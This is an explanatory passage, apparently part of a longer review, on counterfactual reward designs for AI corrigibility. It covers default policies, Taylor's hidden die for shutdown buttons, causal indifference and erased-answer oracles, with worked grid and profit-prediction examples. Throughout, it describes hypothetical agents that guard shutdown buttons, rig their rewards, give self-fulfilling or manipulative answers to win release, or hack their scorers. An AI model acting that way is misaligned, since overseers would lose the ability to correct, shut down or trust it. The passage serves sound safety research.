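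An ordinary reward maximizer makes both settings positive and collects everything. The counterfactual agent has a "safe" default policy of going to the user and staying there. If the agent has already learned how the user makes updates, it can predict that the user would have set the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues find only one reason a counterfactual agent could still have to interfere with its actual reward function, which is to make that function a better guide to the counterfactual one. This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people instead opened the envelope and decided from its contents whether to cooperate with the agent, the agent would have another reason to write in it. Doing so wouldn't change how the agent is rewarded, but it could change what those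 people do.

The remaining incentive to gather information is often welcome, since we usually want an agent to learn more about its task. But it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force, so the rewards themselves have to make doing so unattractive.

A strong argument for the policy counterfactual comes from comparing it with an agent that tries to infer what the user really wants. The designers must specify how the user's behaviour depends on the user's true preferences. The agent never observes those preferences, so it can't check this assumption against data. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may misinterpret everything the user does. The assumption is especially likely to fail when the agent has tampered with the evidence.

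An agent can observe what somebody writes in an envelope. It can learn from experience what leads people to write one thing or another, and use this to predict what they would write in the world where it follows the default policy. As Everitt and colleagues point out, this works if the causes of the reward function are stable and operate in the same way in that world as in the actual one. The method can take a lot of computation, but it replaces an assumption about hidden preferences with a prediction about behaviour, which people can test much more easily.

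Either kind of agent can also plan ahead. If it expects that its reward could turn out to be R1 or R0, it has a reason to remain able to pursue either one until it knows more, which may make it more careful about side effects.

### Doing nothing or only learning

The proof that Y is unriggable doesn't help designers choose a default policy, and a bad choice can ruin the reward even though Y remains unriggable. If the wristband robot's default were to band everyone, even an underage customer would have had a 99% chance of reaching the bar with a band, so the robot would earn almost the full reward for serving people it knew to be underage. If the default were never to give a band, a customer of age would have had one only after a human check, 1 time in 100, and the robot would serve nobody. Both results treat the check as a chance event that comes after the initial state.

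Armstrong describes two standard default policies, both from his stratification scheme. One does nothing, and the other follows a script for finding out about X.

If the default policy is to do nothing, the agent has as little influence as possible on what people would have decided. This default is also easy to specify, at least for an agent with an obvious "off" action. But inaction can have large effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. With the policy counterfactual, the crash would be only hypothetical, but the agent would pursue whatever reward people would have chosen after it. They might have wanted the agent to call an ambulance, even though the real passengers want to get to work. Lindner and colleagues regard designing safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.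 Experts can write a default policy known to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

An idle agent is also different from an absent one. Somebody who watches an expensive robot stand still for an hour may conclude that it is broken and write "get yourself repaired" in the envelope. The original instruction avoids this because it refers to what would have happened if nobody had turned the agent on. But staying off isn't strictly a policy, since a policy specifies only what a running agent does, so the designers have to add the agent's absence to the world model separately. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they compare an agent's performance with a world where nobody deploys it and give that world its own transition probabilities.

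Even using the agent's absence as the default has problems. If nobody turns the agent on, people may try a different agent instead, or never decide what they want. If X is a person pressing a stop button because of something the agent has done, an inactive agent would give them no reason to press it.

A learning policy deals better with people who would make up their minds only if asked. It can ask them, explain the options and wait for an answer. But the answer depends on how the policy words the question. Leading questions would produce distorted answers, and the real agent would then act on them. The policy counterfactual prevents the real agent from steering people towards a reward, but it builds into the reward any steering that the hypothetical learning policy would have done.

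For this reason, the learning policy should be a fixed script that the designers have read, not an instruction to learn as much as possible by any means. An unrestricted learner might do terrible things to gain a little more certainty. The real agent wouldn't have to do the same. If people treated this way would have said they object, the agent has a reason to leave them alone and work out their answer in some other way. But this protection is fragile, because people who had gone through such treatment might say almost anything.

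The choice of default also determines whose answer counts. Armstrong notes in *Reward function learning: the learning process* that, for the robot that has to find out whether to cook or wash, "ask the infant" is just as uninfluenceable as "ask the adult". Under the safe policy in the rocks and diamonds example, the agent goes to the right person and then does nothing to affect what they say, which is a sensible compromise between the two standard defaults.

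### Tests in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on the example of the child who asks its parents about a career. The world is a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Directly north of the start is a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker reward, and directly south is a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

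The standard agent takes its reward from the first parent it visits, and if it asks neither, it keeps an even mixture of the two rewards. The counterfactual agent has the default policy "east, east, east", which would take it to its mother and then into a wall. Its reward is therefore always the one its mother would name.

Both agents learn by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every move. Each state combines the agent's square with its current belief about its reward (banker, doctor, or an even mixture), which makes 36 states. The agents explore at a rate of 0.1, and the researchers ran the learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

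They used four priors over what the parents would say. In the table, "nominal value" is the standard agent's expected reward according to its own learning process, and "true value" is what it gets if the mother's answer is correct.

| Prior (mother's answer first) | Standard agent | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker, doctor for certain | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes money at once | 9.9 |
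| Doctor, doctor for certain | Takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks mother, follows her answer | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 |

Under the first prior, the standard agent already knows that its mother will say "banker", but its reward doesn't become the banker reward until she says it. It therefore makes a five-move trip to hear something it knows, and loses 0.4 compared with walking straight to the money. The counterfactual agent's reward depends only on what its mother would say, so it has no reason to visit her.

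Under the second prior, the standard agent has the opposite fault. Both parents would say "doctor", so asking either one would leave it with a reward worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its even mixture, under which the money counts for 5, so it avoids both parents and takes the money for a nominal 4.9. Under the doctor reward, which it knows either parent would give it, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the move. Not asking doesn't change the counterfactual agent's reward, so that agent goes south for the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

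When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. If the mother's answer is the correct one, the father's is right only when the parents agree, which is half the time. The agent averages 5.2 in those cases and loses 0.3 in the others, for a true value of 2.45. Because the father's answer is no evidence about the mother's here, asking him leaves the agent worse off than asking nobody and taking the money, which has a true value of 4.9.

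The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to its mother, for a net gain of only 0.1. Knowing her answer is worth 0.5, because it lets the agent collect the stethoscope in the half of cases where the money is worthless, and the trip takes four extra moves with a penalty of 0.1 each. If she stood one square further away, the agent would take the money without asking. An agent with an uninfluenceable reward asks a question only when the answer is worth more than the penalty for getting it.

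If the parents always agree, the two learning processes are the same, and both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent's default policy would have asked the mother, but the agent does not need to follow it, because the father's answer shows what she would have said.

The main weakness of these tests is that Armstrong and colleagues defined the mother's answer as correct and also made asking the mother the counterfactual agent's default policy, so they scored that agent by exactly the reward it was maximizing. If the father's answer is correct instead, then under the third prior the standard agent's true value is 5.2 and the counterfactual agent's falls to 2.25. That comparison shows only that an agent does better when the designers have chosen the right person to ask.

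The first two results are more convincing because the faults that the counterfactual construction removes don't depend on how the researchers scored the agents. Going straight to the money is better than going by way of the mother under both the banker reward and the doctor reward, so the standard agent's detour is wasteful whichever parent is right. When both parents would say "doctor", no choice between them could justify taking the money.

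In all four tests, the researchers supplied the rule that the mother's answer decides the reward, and under the first two priors they also supplied her answer. The agents had to learn only where to walk and did not have to work out the counterfactual themselves. A robot with a real envelope would also have to learn how people decide what to write, and predict what they would have written in circumstances it never observes.

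## Rewarding only rare events the agent cannot touch

An agent with a policy counterfactual follows what people would have decided under the default policy. If they press a button because of something the agent did, the agent treats the press only as evidence about what they would have decided in that hypothetical case. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the causal counterfactual for designers who want people to control the agent through what they actually do.

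Jessica Taylor's hidden three-sided die is the simplest version. Let X be the event that a shutdown button ends up pressed, R1 the reward for shutting down safely, and R0 the reward for the agent's ordinary task. Before anyone can use the button, a mechanism rolls a die that the agent can't see:

- 1 time in 1,000, the mechanism pushes the button down, whatever anybody does. This is Y1.
- 1 time in 1,000, it holds the button up, whatever anybody does. This is Y0.
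- The other 998 times, it does nothing, and the button goes down only if somebody pushes it.

The agent gets R1 if Y1 happened, R0 if Y0 happened, and nothing otherwise. As a compound reward:

R = I_Y1 × R1 + I_Y0 × R0

### Why the agent follows the button

The agent can see the button but not the die. If the button is down, the mechanism can't have blocked it, so Y0 is impossible, but Y1 is still possible. The agent will probably earn nothing, because a person is much more likely than the die to have pressed the button. But its only chance of earning anything is through R1, so it shuts down. If the button stays up, Y1 is impossible, and the agent gets on with its task.

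Suppose the agent could make a person more or less likely to push the button. This is how the probabilities work out:

| Chance that the person pushes | Button ends up down | Probability of Y1 if it is down | Button ends up up | Probability of Y0 if it is up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,000 | 1 | 999/1,000 | 1/999 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/500 | 1/2 | 1/500 |
| 1 | 999/1,000 | 1/999 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

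If the person pushes the button more often, it is down more often, but a pressed button is weaker evidence that the die was responsible. These effects cancel exactly, so in each row the chance of a pressed button times the resulting probability of Y1 is 1/1,000. The same is true of the unpressed button and Y0.

Suppose the agent can earn 100 from its task or 1 from shutting down. With a compound reward based on X itself, it expects 50.5 if the person is equally likely to push the button or not, and 100 if it keeps everybody away from the button. With the die, it expects (1 + 100)/1,000, or 0.101, whether or not it keeps people away. If guarding the button would reduce what it earns from the task by 5, guarding lowers its expected reward to 0.096. The agent therefore has a reason not to guard the button and no reason to push it, because force on the button makes no difference in the only cases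 where the agent gets a reward.

People have a button that nearly always works. The mechanism overrides them 1 time in 1,000, however often they push, either by blocking a push or by pressing the button when they would have left it alone.

The die can be any random event outside the agent's control. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) suggests a chaotic process, or a past result that somebody has recorded but not yet revealed. A rarer event gives people more control, but AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in the post's discussion against making it extremely rare. If the agent cares only about what happens in one case in a trillion, far-fetched hypotheses about the world can become more likely than the mechanism having worked as designed, and the agent will act on them. A probability of 1 in 1,000 makes this much less of a problem, and people lose very little control.

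Until the agent sees the button, it gives the two rewards equal weight. Like a policy counterfactual agent that is unsure of its reward, it has a reason to stay able to pursue either one, but this can waste effort. Armstrong notes that even when a person clearly intends to press the button, the agent devotes half its preparations to the case where the press fails. Designers can change the proportions by loading the die or multiplying one reward by a constant, but only in advance. The main objections to the method are that the same disregard for what is likely can lead the agent to accept bad bets or plan against people whose button has failed.

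### What the rare events have to satisfy

Definition 10 in the June 2018 paper generalizes the die to any event X. Y1 and Y0 can stand in for X and not-X if they meet four conditions:

1. Y1 and Y0 are unriggable.
2. After every history h, Y1 is no more likely than X, and Y0 is no more likely than not-X, whatever policy the agent follows from then on. In symbols, I_Y1(h) ≤ min over π of I_X^π(h), and I_Y0(h) ≤ min over π of (1 − I_X^π(h)).
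3. I_Y1 is independent of R1, and I_Y0 is independent of R0.
4. After every history h, I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) is greater than zero.

Unriggability stops the agent from choosing its reward by influencing which rare event occurs. An agent that preferred R0 would lean on the button if doing so made the mechanism more likely to jam.

The upper limits on Y1 and Y0 make X good evidence about them. The agent can reduce the probability of a press to 1/1,000 by keeping everyone away, but no further, because the die may still press the button. This is exactly the probability of Y1, so the condition holds. Once the agent sees that the button has stayed up, the probability of X is zero, so the probability of Y1 must be zero too. If the mechanism were worn and sometimes fired without moving the button, an agent that saw the button up would still have some reason to shut down.

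Independence prevents the circumstances of a rare event from changing what the agent does. Suppose the mechanism presses the button through a power surge that also wrecks the factory. After any press, the agent would choose the shutdown procedure that works best in a wrecked factory, even though a person had probably pressed the button and the factory was fine. In the short post *Translation "counterfactual"*, Armstrong makes a closely related objection to the method. A press by a person and a press by a random mechanism are different events, so the expected rewards after them will generally differ. If somebody presses the button because of a fire that the agent can't see, the agent shuts down as if there were no fire, because the die is no more likely to press the button during a fire than at any other time.

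The condition on the sum ensures that the agent never finds out that neither rare event happened. If it did, it would expect zero reward from every action and would have no reason to obey the button. The definition assumes that this can't happen, but designers would have to enforce it, because the agent could look at the die early to learn which reward to prepare for. In 998 cases out of 1,000, it would learn that neither event happened. The agent would lose nothing by looking, since it gets no reward in those cases anyway, but people could no longer rely on the button.

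The February 2018 version of the paper required I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) to equal the same constant after every history, and had no independence condition. This makes the mathematics easier, because after a press the reward is that constant times R1. But the die does not meet this requirement in most cases. Before anyone touches the button, the sum is 2/1,000. After a press, it is 1/1,000 divided by the probability that the button would go down, which equals 2/1,000 only if that probability was one half. The later conditions allow the sum to change as the agent learns.

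The button example in the February version also appears to swap the two rare events. According to the example, a successful press means that the automatic press didn't happen but the block might have. A successful press actually rules out the block.

### Proof that the agent follows X

Theorem 11 says that once X is certain, whatever the agent does next, an agent maximizing the causal counterfactual reward follows a policy that maximizes R1. Once not-X is certain, it follows a policy that maximizes R0. The proof for X uses each of the four conditions:

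1. After the history h, the probability of not-X is zero under every policy. Since Y0 can't be more likely than not-X, I_Y0(h) = 0.
2. I_Y0(h) is the average of I_Y0 over all the ways the history could continue. An indicator variable is never negative, so an average of zero means that I_Y0 is zero on every possible continuation. The agent's reward is now just I_Y1 × R1.
3. I_Y1(h) + I_Y0(h) is greater than zero, so I_Y1(h) must be greater than zero.
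4. I_Y1 and R1 are independent, so the expected value of I_Y1 × R1 under a policy π is I_Y1(h) times the expected value of R1 under π.
5. Y1 is unriggable, so I_Y1(h) is the same for every policy. The agent is maximizing R1 times a fixed positive number, which is the same as maximizing R1.

The proof for not-X is the same with the labels exchanged.

An agent may not be able to see the button perfectly, but the February version points out that near-certainty is enough, because the number of policies is finite and a small enough change in the probabilities can't make a worse policy the best one. In the die example, misreading the button 1 time in 100 is slightly too often. When the agent reads "down", Y1 is 99 times as likely as Y0, however rare they both are. With the rewards above, the agent compares 99 × 1 for shutting down with 1 × 100 for carrying on, so it narrowly prefers to carry on.

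Designers can fix this by making R1 ten times larger. Unlike in an ordinary compound reward, a larger R1 gives the agent no reason to press the button, because the agent can't affect how often R1 counts.

### Repairing the wristband robot

In the wristband example, the human's ID check can replace the die. X is still the event that the customer has a band when the drinks come round. Y1 is the event that the customer is of age and a human checks them, and Y0 is the event that the customer is underage and a human checks them. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink if Y1 happened and loses 1 if Y0 happened. The wristband reward does not change.

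These events meet the conditions. The robot can't change the customer's age or whether a human checks it, so both events are unriggable. A human who checks somebody of age makes sure they have a band, so Y1 never happens without X. Likewise, Y0 never happens without not-X. A check that finds nothing wrong leaves no trace, so the robot can never be sure there was no check. Once the robot has seen whether the customer has a band, it learns nothing more about the check, so the probabilities of Y1 and Y0 no longer depend on what it does about the drink.

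To work out these probabilities, take 300 customers who look old enough and get a band. On average, humans check 2 who are of age and 1 who is underage. The underage customer loses the band, which leaves 299 customers with bands, including the 2 of age who had a check. The probability of Y1 for a customer who still has a band is therefore 2/299. The same reasoning gives the other cases where nobody corrects the robot:

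| Customer looks | Robot's first action | Probability of Y1 | Probability of Y0 | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old enough | Give band | 2/299 | 0 | Serve |
| Old enough | Withhold band | 0 | 1/298 | Refuse |
| Underage | Give band | 1/298 | 0 | Serve |
| Underage | Withhold band | 0 | 2/299 | Refuse |

The appendix to the paper gives 1/299 for a customer who looks underage and keeps a band, which is one of several arithmetic errors that don't affect the robot's behaviour. If a human adds a band, Y1 is certain, and if a human takes one away, Y0 is certain. If the robot asks for ID, the event that matches the customer's age has a probability of 1/100, and the other is impossible. In every case, the robot does best to serve a drink if and only if the customer has a band.

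Now consider the robot's first decision. Of 300 customers who look old enough, the 2 who are of age and get a check will end up with bands whether the robot gave them one, withheld it or asked for ID. The 1 underage customer who gets a check will end up without a band. If the robot serves by the band, it therefore expects 2/300 from the drinks reward whatever it does at the door. For a customer who looks underage, it expects 1/300. The totals per customer are:

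| Customer looks | Robot's first action | Drinks reward | Wristband reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old enough | Give band | 2/300 | −1/300 | 1/300 |
| Old enough | Withhold band | 2/300 | −2/300 | 0 |
| Old enough | Ask for ID | 2/300 | −1 | −298/300 |
| Underage | Give band | 1/300 | −2/300 | −1/300 |
| Underage | Withhold band | 1/300 | −1/300 | 0 |
| Underage | Ask for ID | 1/300 | −1 | −299/300 |

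The drinks reward is now the same for all three actions, so the robot makes its first decision as it would with the wristband reward alone. It gives bands to customers who look old enough, withholds them from the rest, and later serves whoever has a band. If the designers made the drinks reward 100 times larger, it would still be the same for all three actions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke reach the same conclusion in Proposition 12, but their proof needs a correction. They treat a rare event and serving a drink as independent at the robot's first step. The two are correlated, because the robot serves according to the band and the band is evidence about the rare events. The direct calculation does not assume independence.

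The repaired causal counterfactual robot behaves like the policy counterfactual robot when both act optimally, but they would respond differently after a mistake. Suppose each has wrongly withheld a band from a customer who looks old enough, and no human has stepped in. The policy counterfactual robot serves the drink anyway because the customer is probably of age, while the causal counterfactual robot refuses because the missing band rules out Y1. The causal counterfactual robot also has less reason to find out the customer's age, and would ask for ID only if the penalty for asking were below 1/300, compared with 1/3 for the policy counterfactual robot.

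### Advantages over a compensating payment

Armstrong's original proposal paid the agent compensation so that it wouldn't mind how an event turned out. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) gives an example of how an agent can exploit such adjustments. People will later choose whether an AI should pursue goal u or goal v, and each choice is equally likely. The AI also holds a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning. If it wins, it can use the money to score 1 on whichever goal people chose. If it loses, it scores 0 on u and 0.5 on v.

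If the AI leaves people alone, it can expect 0.1 when they choose u and 0.55 when they choose v, for an average of 0.325. If it instead arranges for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins, it scores 1 whenever they choose u and 0.5 whenever they choose v. People are now much less likely to choose u than before, so a correction designed to cancel the AI's influence restores the original weights of one half each. This gives the AI 0.75, more than twice what it would get by leaving people alone.

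Taylor pointed out in the discussion that the causal version doesn't have this problem. If a random mechanism forces the choice of u, the ticket still wins only 1 time in 10, whatever the AI has arranged with people. The AI expects 0.1 in that case and 0.55 when the mechanism forces v, so the average stays at 0.325. Fixing the weights after the fact lets the AI decide which circumstances go with which choice, while forcing the choice prevents this.

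Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify another advantage, which concerns what the agent does before anyone presses the button. They use the name "causal indifference" and replace the die with an intervention in the agent's causal model. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without changing anything that would normally cause it. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes:

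expected R0 if an intervention sets the instruction to "continue" + expected R1 if an intervention sets it to "shut down"

Taylor's die physically carries out each of these two interventions with a small probability, and the agent's reward under the die is the same sum multiplied by that probability.

An agent with a compensating reward makes its early plans as if no shutdown instruction could arrive. It might therefore build other agents to help with its task and give them no way to shut down. A causally indifferent agent avoids this because half of its objective depends on being able to shut down when told to.

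Their Proposition 17 says when this is enough to make an agent "shutdown instructable", a property with three parts. The agent always shuts down when told to, the human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better than letting the agent continue, and shutting down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral baseline, in expectation. In the proposition, R1 is a penalty of k for failing to shut down. It makes two assumptions:

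- At least one available policy always obeys a shutdown instruction.
- For every large enough k, the policies that are best by the agent's objective already satisfy the conditions about when the human asks and whether shutdown is harmful.

The model is finite, so any policy that sometimes disobeys does so with at least some minimum probability. If k is large enough, the expected penalty exceeds anything the policy could gain from the ordinary task, and an obedient policy has a higher expected reward.

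The corresponding result for compensating payments needs a much stronger assumption, that the agent can still obey after any earlier action its objective might recommend. But the second assumption of Proposition 17 is also strong. It requires that an agent with no reason to influence the human will leave the human well enough informed to give the right instruction. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly, and they include an example where the resulting agent is not instructable.

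John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses the same pair of interventions but gives each to a separate subagent. One subagent pursues the ordinary task and acts as if the button will certainly stay up. The other pursues shutdown and acts as if somebody will certainly press it. Either can veto any action, and the whole agent then takes a default action. Since each subagent is sure what the button will do, both are willing to agree that whichever turns out to be right will take control. For a button that people can press at any time, the design has one subagent for each possible time of the first press and one for the case where nobody presses it.

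The veto gives a protection the die lacks. An agent that adds two rewards together may sacrifice some of its ability to shut down if this greatly improves its ordinary work, whereas the shutdown subagent can refuse any plan that is worse for shutdown than the default. But if the default is to do nothing, the subagent may refuse every plan, because doing nothing already serves its goal. To avoid this, the designers would need a shutdown goal that the agent can serve better by acting.

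In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) lets the agent refuse a change to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing the change in other ways. The agent's reward is the value it predicts its action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It therefore does best by accepting the change and otherwise acting as it would if it refused. This method uses neither a random event nor an intervention on the button.

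## A prediction system rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

The shutdown button needs two rare events because the agent has two possible goals, but one is enough for an AI whose only job is to make accurate predictions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use one rare event to control an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions.

An oracle can still affect the world through what people do with its answers. If its designers reward it for accuracy, it has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. A prediction that a company will go bankrupt, for example, may scare off the investors who were keeping it afloat. A very capable oracle might also find an answer that persuades somebody to release it, and could then give itself the maximum reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that such an answer exists and that the oracle can find it.

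### Erased answers and published answers

After the oracle answers a question, a random mechanism occasionally erases the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E. What happens next depends on the mechanism:

- **If it erases the answer**, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the true value to emerge, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
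- **If it doesn't**, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to release it. If its answer is erased, nobody reads it, and if the answer is not erased, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anybody reads it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper, draws both cases as causal diagrams and calls them "reward mode" and "read mode". The answer has no effect on the world in reward mode and no effect on the reward in read mode, so the oracle never gains by changing the world.

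The reward is a causal counterfactual with a single term:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is the score. As with the die and the button, the oracle must have no influence over the rare event. But it answers as if erasure were certain, because it gets no reward otherwise, so it doesn't need any evidence about whether the event has happened.

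### Why the best answer is the expected value given erasure

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. The most familiar example is negative squared error, −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 always loses 25, while an answer of 0 loses either 0 or 100, for an average loss of 50.

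Any strictly convex function g gives a rule of this kind:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

If the expected value of F is m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) × g′(o). This is the height, at m, of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o = m. With g(o) = o², the score is negative squared error plus F², which doesn't depend on the answer.

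Now put squared error into the oracle's reward. Let m and V be the mean and variance of F given that an erasure happens. Then:

expected reward = −P(E) × [V + (m − o)²]

Nobody reads an erased answer, so m and V are the same whatever the oracle answers. The oracle can't change P(E) either. All it can do is make the last term zero by answering m, the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

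Without erasure, m and V would both depend on o, and the oracle could gain by choosing an answer that made the world more predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast can't affect what it predicts, and proves that the usual rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts when this assumption is false. Erasure makes the assumption true in the only cases that affect the oracle's reward.

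An answer can be any length, and people can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability. With g(o) = o² in the general formula, an outcome of probability p has an expected score of p² if the oracle reports p honestly. In an election where the candidates' chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the oracle therefore names the favourite, which gives an expected score of 0.25.

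Ordinary squared error would fail here because the oracle could name somebody who wasn't running, give that person a probability of zero, and get a perfect score. The F² term matters in this case because the oracle chooses which outcome F refers to.

### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes:

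0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × prediction

The baseline is what the company would have earned with no public prediction. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a company's identity as input, predicts that company's profit, and learns only from erased answers.

The network's mean squared error on erased answers falls to zero, but its error on published answers does not. To see why, take a company with a baseline of 6:

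| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if it is public | Error if it is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

The trained network predicts 6, which is correct when the answer is erased. When people read the prediction, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. Every company's public profit is 30% above the prediction, so the squared error is 0.09 times the square of the baseline. The average squared baseline for the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error is about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because the network's predictions already maximize its reward.

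A prediction p confirms itself when p = 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × p, which makes p 1.75 times the baseline, or 10.5 for this company. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would predict 10.5 and be exactly right. It could get there without planning to, because if the network learned from public results, each round of retraining would close 40% of the remaining gap, moving its prediction from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and so on towards 10.5.

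This experiment illustrates the formula but provides little evidence about safety. The network only has to learn 26 numbers. It has no model of its readers and no way to look for an answer that would manipulate them.

### An answer about a world where nobody has read it

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is the wrong world once somebody has. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn is told 6 when the true figure is 7.8.

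But more than one answer may remain true after publication. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success depends on what the oracle announces. Announcements of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, so an oracle that chooses among them also chooses the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values. People might react to the whole set or to any part of it, and the set must contain exactly the outcomes that these reactions can produce. The oracle must report the smallest such set, so that it has no choice between answers.

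If people respond smoothly, and a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the answer can be a simple range. It runs from what would happen with no answer to the self-confirming value that repeated questioning would reach. For the company in the table, this is 6 to 10.5. (This also requires that the reaction to a range is never more extreme than the reactions to the values in it.)

Heitzig is right that the counterfactual answer isn't a forecast of what will happen, but it is sometimes more useful than one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A system that gets the best possible score for published predictions will predict exactly 70% for this patient. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying,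 so the prediction is wrong by 20 points. Any higher prediction would trigger the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and so would be wrong by more than 50 points.

Suppose the hospital gives only ordinary care when it has no prediction. A counterfactual oracle then predicts a 90% risk, the patient gets extra care, and the risk falls to 20%. The prediction is badly wrong about what actually happens, but the patient is much better off because of it.

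A counterfactual answer can also exist when no published forecast could be right. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases, while a low forecast leads to many. The number of cases that would occur if no forecast were published is still well defined.

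### The price of real erasures

In the hospital example, each time the mechanism erases a prediction, the hospital has to manage without it, and a patient who needed extra care may not get it. Designers can make erasures rarer, but the oracle learns only from erased predictions. At an erasure rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about a million questions to get a thousand training examples.

In machine learning terms, an erasure selects an episode for training (Dai, 2019, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*). Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that a simple sequence predictor can replace the oracle, so no reward function is needed.

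Random selection has an advantage over ordinary training on past data, because a system that can't predict which answers will be used for training can't behave well in training and differently in use. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme that chooses training examples only after the system has answered. The guarantee covers the oracle's answers, but not what happens after people read them. The company network predicts 6 whether or not anyone reads its answer, but the prediction is correct only when nobody does.

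The method also limits people to questions whose answers an automatic system can score after an erasure, so somebody has to find out the truth without the oracle's help. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be prepared to test it whenever the mechanism erases the answer. If they skip the test or score the answer badly, the answers they read will be unreliable too.

### Whether the scorer can resist the oracle

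Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Dai suggested keeping the answer in protected memory until someone has independently recorded the truth, then having a simple program measure the distance between the two. AI safety researcher Alex Turner replied that the scorer is still a physical system, and that even if designers make it hard to hack, the oracle will still be looking for ways to hack it.

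Christiano answered that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, wouldn't push the oracle towards hacking the scorer. But it might still produce an oracle with the wrong aim. Dai pointed out that an oracle trying to minimize its true error and one trying to minimize the error the scorer records behave identically until one of them gets a chance to cheat. Even an oracle trying to minimize its true error could do so by breaking out and changing the outcome. Designers therefore need an oracle that minimizes its error while ignoring its own influence on the outcome. Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent to train.

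The zero reward for published answers has a similar weakness, because it protects people only if the oracle optimizes for nothing beyond the current question. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards could use a published answer to get itself released and collect them. Armstrong and O'Rourke state this condition, but it is hard to guarantee. Partly for this reason, Dai thought their description of the design as "safe and useful" was wrong or misleading.

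Hudson's experiments partly test whether training can remove an incentive to steer decisions. The models predict the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker uses the predictions to choose one. When training rewarded the models for influencing this choice, they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Their predictions for the chosen actions became more accurate, but their accuracy over all eight actions fell sharply.

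Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to steer, this time without rewarding their influence on the choice. This method, which is close to training on erased answers, reduced the steering. Having two slightly different predictions compete, so that one gained whatever the other lost, reduced it faster and further. The results are encouraging, but the models were small and had no scorer to attack.

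### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking another oracle after an erasure defeats the design. Suppose the company with a baseline of 6 has a main oracle and a backup, each with a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, and people ask the backup whenever the main oracle's answer is erased.

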